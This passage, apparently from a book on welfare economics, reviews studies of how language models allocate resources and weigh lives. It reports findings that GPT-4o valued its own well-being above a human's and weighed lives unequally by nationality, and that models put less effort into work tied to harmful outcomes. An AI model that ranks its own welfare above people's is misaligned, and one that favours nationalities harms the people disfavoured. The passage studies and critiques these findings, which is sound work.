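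Some programs apply a welfare function to the clauses of a request instead of to people. *Balancing Act* (2024) has a language model write several possible objectives for a program that allocates resources, and scores each by how well it fits each clause of a user's request. It then picks the objective with the highest total, product or minimum of these scores. All three formulas come from welfare economics, and choosing by the highest minimum here guards against neglecting any one clause.

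### How language models share things out

If designers give a language model no formula and simply ask it to allocate something, its choices may still follow a pattern. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 language models as allocators. Each model handed out reading-comprehension or mathematics tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. Shi and colleagues counted each task a recipient got as a benefit to it, like a paid job. They measured efficiency by successes relative to cost, and fairness by how equally the allocator shared the tasks. The final score multiplied the two, much as the AI Economist's objective did. They also tried some simple rules:

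| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best language model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst language model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

The 20 models that Shi and colleagues tested look more like poor allocators than committed utilitarians, although the paper concludes that most had a strong utilitarian orientation. All 20 shared the tasks less equally than random choice did, but none reached 60 per cent of the efficiency of the rule that picked efficient recipients. Fifteen scored below random choice. The paper also found that several models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual performance.

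"Utilitarian" is also the wrong word for a preference for efficiency in this test. If each task gives its recipient one unit of welfare, a hundred tasks give a hundred units however they are divided, so a utilitarian would be indifferent between the divisions. The efficiency measure is based on how well the recipients do the work, which may benefit someone else. The test therefore shows how models balance output against equal shares, which is as much a management question as a welfarist one.

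The models' choices were easy to shift. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Across ten models, promising rewards for equal shares or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised fairness by an average of 0.08 and lowered efficiency by about 7 points. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the ranking is out of date, but anyone who uses a newer model to allocate something should check whether its choices shift as easily.

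Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared four models from 2024 with human subjects. They used problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in 2007, and added some of their own. In one of the new ones, two people value three goods differently. The first values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. Three of the possible divisions are:

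| Aim | First person gets | Second person gets | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | (80, 40) |
| Best for the worse off | Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | (45, 65) |
| Perfect equality | Good 3 | Good 1 | (35, 35) |

Across the original problems, people chose perfectly equal divisions more often than any other type, while the models tended to choose efficient ones. In one problem, 32.6 per cent of people chose the perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did.

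The result changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a short list of divisions to choose from. GPT-4o then picked the perfectly equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never picked it. When the models had to devise a division themselves, they often gave each good to whoever valued it most, one good at a time, and made mistakes in comparing values. Their choices from the list are therefore better evidence of which divisions they favour, because the first experiment partly measured how well they searched for one.

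Hosseini and Khanna describe the gap between models and people as a lack of alignment with human values. But in all but one of the original problems, some alternative to an equal division was better for at least one person and worse for nobody. In the example with three goods, an equal division requires throwing one good away, and both people would be better off with either of the other two divisions. A model that copied the human choices more closely would level down more often. Someone who accepts Keller's complaint would count that as a fault in the people's choices, and the experiment can't show whether they are right.

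Tests based on moral dilemmas are just as sensitive to wording. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked OpenAI's models "Should I pull the lever?", where pulling it would divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, and wanted a yes or a no. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated their experiment with four versions of each question. When the question neither asked for advice nor named a famous dilemma, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 per cent of the time, as OpenAI's reasoning models did. This answer doesn't show that a model adds up welfare, because leximin also favours saving the larger group, as we saw with Taurek's case.

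### Exchange rates between lives

An allocator might also give some people's welfare more weight than others'. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the weights implicit in language models' choices. They described two possible outcomes to a model, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved, and told it to choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders. From the answers, they estimated a utility for each option, allowing for randomness in the model's choices.

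Across 23 models, larger ones gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems have emerged in these models, and that some of the values are disturbing. They estimate that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

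They calculated these exchange rates by fitting the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

to the estimated utility of saving *N* people from each country. If two countries have the same *a* but their values of *b* differ by *d*, one life in the favoured country is worth *e*^(*d*/*a*) lives in the other. Suppose *d* is 1. The exchange rate is 2.7 if *a* is 1, about 10 if *a* is 0.43, and 148 if *a* is 0.2. A small *a* means that the model pays little attention to how many people are saved. A very unequal exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference between countries together with a poor response to numbers.

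For people from a single country, the curve also makes saving 2,000 rather than 1,000 exactly as large an improvement as saving two rather than one. Utilitarians would reject that, and so would prioritarians if all the people are equally badly off. If the curve describes GPT-4o's choices correctly, those choices don't fit any of the standard welfare functions, even with unequal weights. The experiment wasn't a test of welfarism, though, since many of the outcomes, such as AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, had little to do with human welfare.

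*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects to the forced choice. It asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries, first on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant that the lives were equally valuable, and then on a four-point scale with no midpoint. The ranking of countries appeared only on the four-point scale, where the model had to favour one side. This is a strong objection to calling the ranking a system of values, because forced choices can be consistent without reflecting values. For example, a person who has to choose between two numbers may always say seven without thinking that seven is better.

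The objection is weaker where a choice really is forced. A hospital program with one bed and two patients must still choose between them if it rates their lives as equally valuable. If it broke every tie in favour of the same nationality, the effect on patients would be just as bad whether or not we called this tendency a value. Designers could avoid this by letting the model rate two claims as equal and drawing lots whenever it does.

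Most welfare functions also require a measure of how much better one option is than another, not just a consistent order of preference. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models' numerical judgements about what a person would pay for different things. If a model estimates that someone would pay 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay 10 to exchange the 20-dollar item for the 30-dollar one. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. This is compatible with the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. But a program that added up such numbers could reach different decisions depending on which questions had produced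 them.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these rankings affect anything else a model does. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models and again found consistent rankings, which predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to estimate them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high, such as saving people of a favoured nationality, and others low.

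Other language models then judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, they preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, since they preferred the work 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt just urged the model to do well. Attaching a plainly harmful outcome made the work worse, so that it won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work that had no outcome attached.

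Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking is no evidence that a model will act on it in other contexts. Their experiment supports this well for effort, but writing a better essay is very different from deciding who gets treatment. They also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' advice about charitable donations did follow the models' stated preferences. Such advice is much closer to what an allocation program does, so a hospital can't assume that the bias Mazeika and colleagues found would disappear in use. The hospital would have to test the model on the decisions it will actually make, for example by changing only a patient's nationality and checking whether the recommendation changes.
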